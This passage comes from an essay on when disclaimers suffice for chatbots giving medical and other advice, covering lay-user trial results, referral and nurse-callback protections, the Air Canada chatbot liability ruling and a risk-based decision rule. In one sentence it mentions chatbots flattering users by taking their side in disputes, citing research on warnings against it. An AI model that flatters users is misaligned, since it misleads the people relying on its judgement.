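Bean and colleagues ran a trial of LLMs for medical consultation with 1,298 members of the public. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the LLMs identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios when tested alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Blanchard and colleagues add that people with an LLM were no better at identifying the condition or choosing what kind of care to seek than people who used their ordinary resources.

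*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* attributes much of this problem to what happens before the model has a proper case to work on. In a typical test, the model receives a description that somebody has already organised. A person at home has to decide what to mention, and a hip patient who types "my leg feels tight" may not think to mention the six hours he spent in a car. Doctors draw out much of this information by asking questions. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases.

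This makes accuracy figures risky to disclose. A facts box that stated "identifies the right condition 95% of the time" would be true of the models in the trial but would badly mislead the people using them. The hospital should measure how often patients make the right decision with its chatbot, and print that figure instead.

Because trials take time to run and publish, many people now use newer models than those tested in the trial, which appeared in 2026. Newer models may ask better questions, which could narrow the gap. Higher scores on written cases would not show that the gap had narrowed, because the models in the trial already scored almost 95% on them.

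There is little newer evidence from lay users. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the registration of a trial that compared people using the LLM DeepSeek with people using a search engine. The trial enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but its results appear to be unpublished. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review from October 2026, found only four studies that met its criteria. All four tested older systems that follow fixed rules, so they provide almost no evidence about LLMs.

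### Protections that ask less of the user

The most direct protection is to fix the fault. A company can connect its chatbot to documents that experts have checked, or train it to behave differently. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warnings about flattery had little clear effect on how people judged their own behaviour, and suggested that chatbots ask people questions about a dispute before taking their side.

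Sometimes the fault is in how the chatbot presents its advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes only "I feel dizzy". The chatbot mixes self-care tips with emergency warnings and leaves the questions it needs to ask until the end, which a dizzy person may never reach. The paper also cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional, so an unclear reply can easily affect that decision.

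If a company can't fix a fault, it can stop the chatbot from answering the questions it affects, for example by having it refer every question about calf pain to the ward. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that prohibitions also take away options that help some people. A chatbot that refused every question about medicines couldn't tell someone whether to take a tablet with food, and that person might turn to a worse source.

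A company can also require a step before the user accepts an answer. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing healthier meals, some people had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, ask to see it, or wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing people the suggestion and an explanation, but people liked them less. Clicking "I have checked this" would probably become as automatic as accepting terms of service. It would be better to ask the man which blood pressure tablets he takes, because he could answer without knowing why it matters.

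Finally, the system can pass the case to a person. In the invented hospital's records, the chatbot wrongly advised 14 patients with calf pain or swelling to wait. Suppose four in five patients complete each step required of them, and a nurse who phones a patient tries twice.

| Protection | What the patient has to do | Errors caught, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| A notice above the chat | See it, understand it, connect it with his own leg, and ring despite being told to wait | About 6 |
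| The chatbot sends every calf question to the ward | Ring | About 11 |
| A nurse rings everyone who asks about a calf | Answer one of two calls | About 13 |

The notice could work much better than this if the hospital tested and improved it. But four steps have to go right for the notice to work, and only one for the nurse's call. The nurses would have to ring 90 patients, 50 of whom did not need urgent care, and someone would have to cover nights and weekends. None of the three protections would catch the other 6 dangerous errors, which did not concern calves.

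### Liability and the Air Canada chatbot

Liability for one wrong answer gives a company a reason to prevent the next. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns an airline's chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline refused because it did not allow applications after travel.

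The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. Air Canada relied on that link, and also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called the second argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

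The correct information was one click away, and disclosing it there did not protect Air Canada. However, the decision doesn't mention any warning that the chatbot could be wrong. Moffatt had to show that relying on the chatbot's answer was reasonable, and a prominent warning might have made that harder. Air Canada also pointed to the terms of its contract but failed to produce them. A company that gave a clear warning and produced its contract terms could therefore argue that its case was different, and a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts.

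Liability works best when the injured person discovers the mistake and can prove it. Moffatt learned of the error when the airline refused the claim, and had a screenshot as proof. If the man who took ibuprofen develops kidney trouble a month later, he may never connect it with the chatbot. Even if he does, he would have to prove that the answer caused the damage, and money would not restore his kidneys. Courts can also hold the user responsible. Blanchard and colleagues note that judges in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing documents with AI-invented citations. That makes sense for lawyers, who are trained to check citations, but patients have no comparable training.

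### A rule for choosing

Three questions can help a company or hospital decide whether disclosure is enough. How serious is the harm if someone acts on a wrong answer? Can the user detect the error in time? Can the user do anything to prevent the harm?

If the harm is small and easy to reverse, a notice is enough. If it is serious, disclosure should be the main protection only when the answers to the second and third questions are both yes and a test with real users confirms those answers. Otherwise the provider needs a protection that works for people who never read the notice. If it can't find one that makes the risk acceptable, it should not offer that use.

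The second question is often the hardest to satisfy in medicine. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, points out that lay users have few independent ways to check a recommendation. But they may recognise situations where the system is unreliable. For example, a hip patient who can't tell that "wait until Monday" is wrong can still notice that his calf is sore.

| Case | Harm if wrong | Can the user detect it? | Can the user act? | What the provider should do |
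|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe with too much salt | Small | Usually | Yes | Print a general notice |
| Code that a programmer tests before use | Can be serious | Often, by running it | Yes, by correcting it | Describe known weaknesses |
| An airline's refund rule | Hundreds of dollars | Not before paying | Only by checking with staff | Fix the answer, and pay for mistakes |
| Ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets | Can be serious | Rarely | Yes, by asking a pharmacist | Ask which tablets, and refer risky combinations |
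| Calf pain after a hip replacement | Can be fatal | Not the error, but he can recognise the symptom | Yes, by ringing the ward | Send every case to the ward, with the notice as a backup |
| A hospital alert that misses sepsis | Can be fatal | No | Hardly | Train staff and monitor the alert |

The rule leaves some judgement to the provider. A rare error may not justify refusing thousands of useful answers, and a person with no doctor may be better off with an imperfect chatbot than with nothing. The provider should compare the chatbot with what users would otherwise do, which is why the group using ordinary resources in Bean and colleagues' study is so useful.

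Whether disclosure is enough can also change while the chatbot stays the same. If the ward stops answering its telephone at night, a patient who understands the notice at 2 am still has nobody to ring. The hospital would then have to give patients another number that is staffed at night, or have a nurse on duty take over the conversation.
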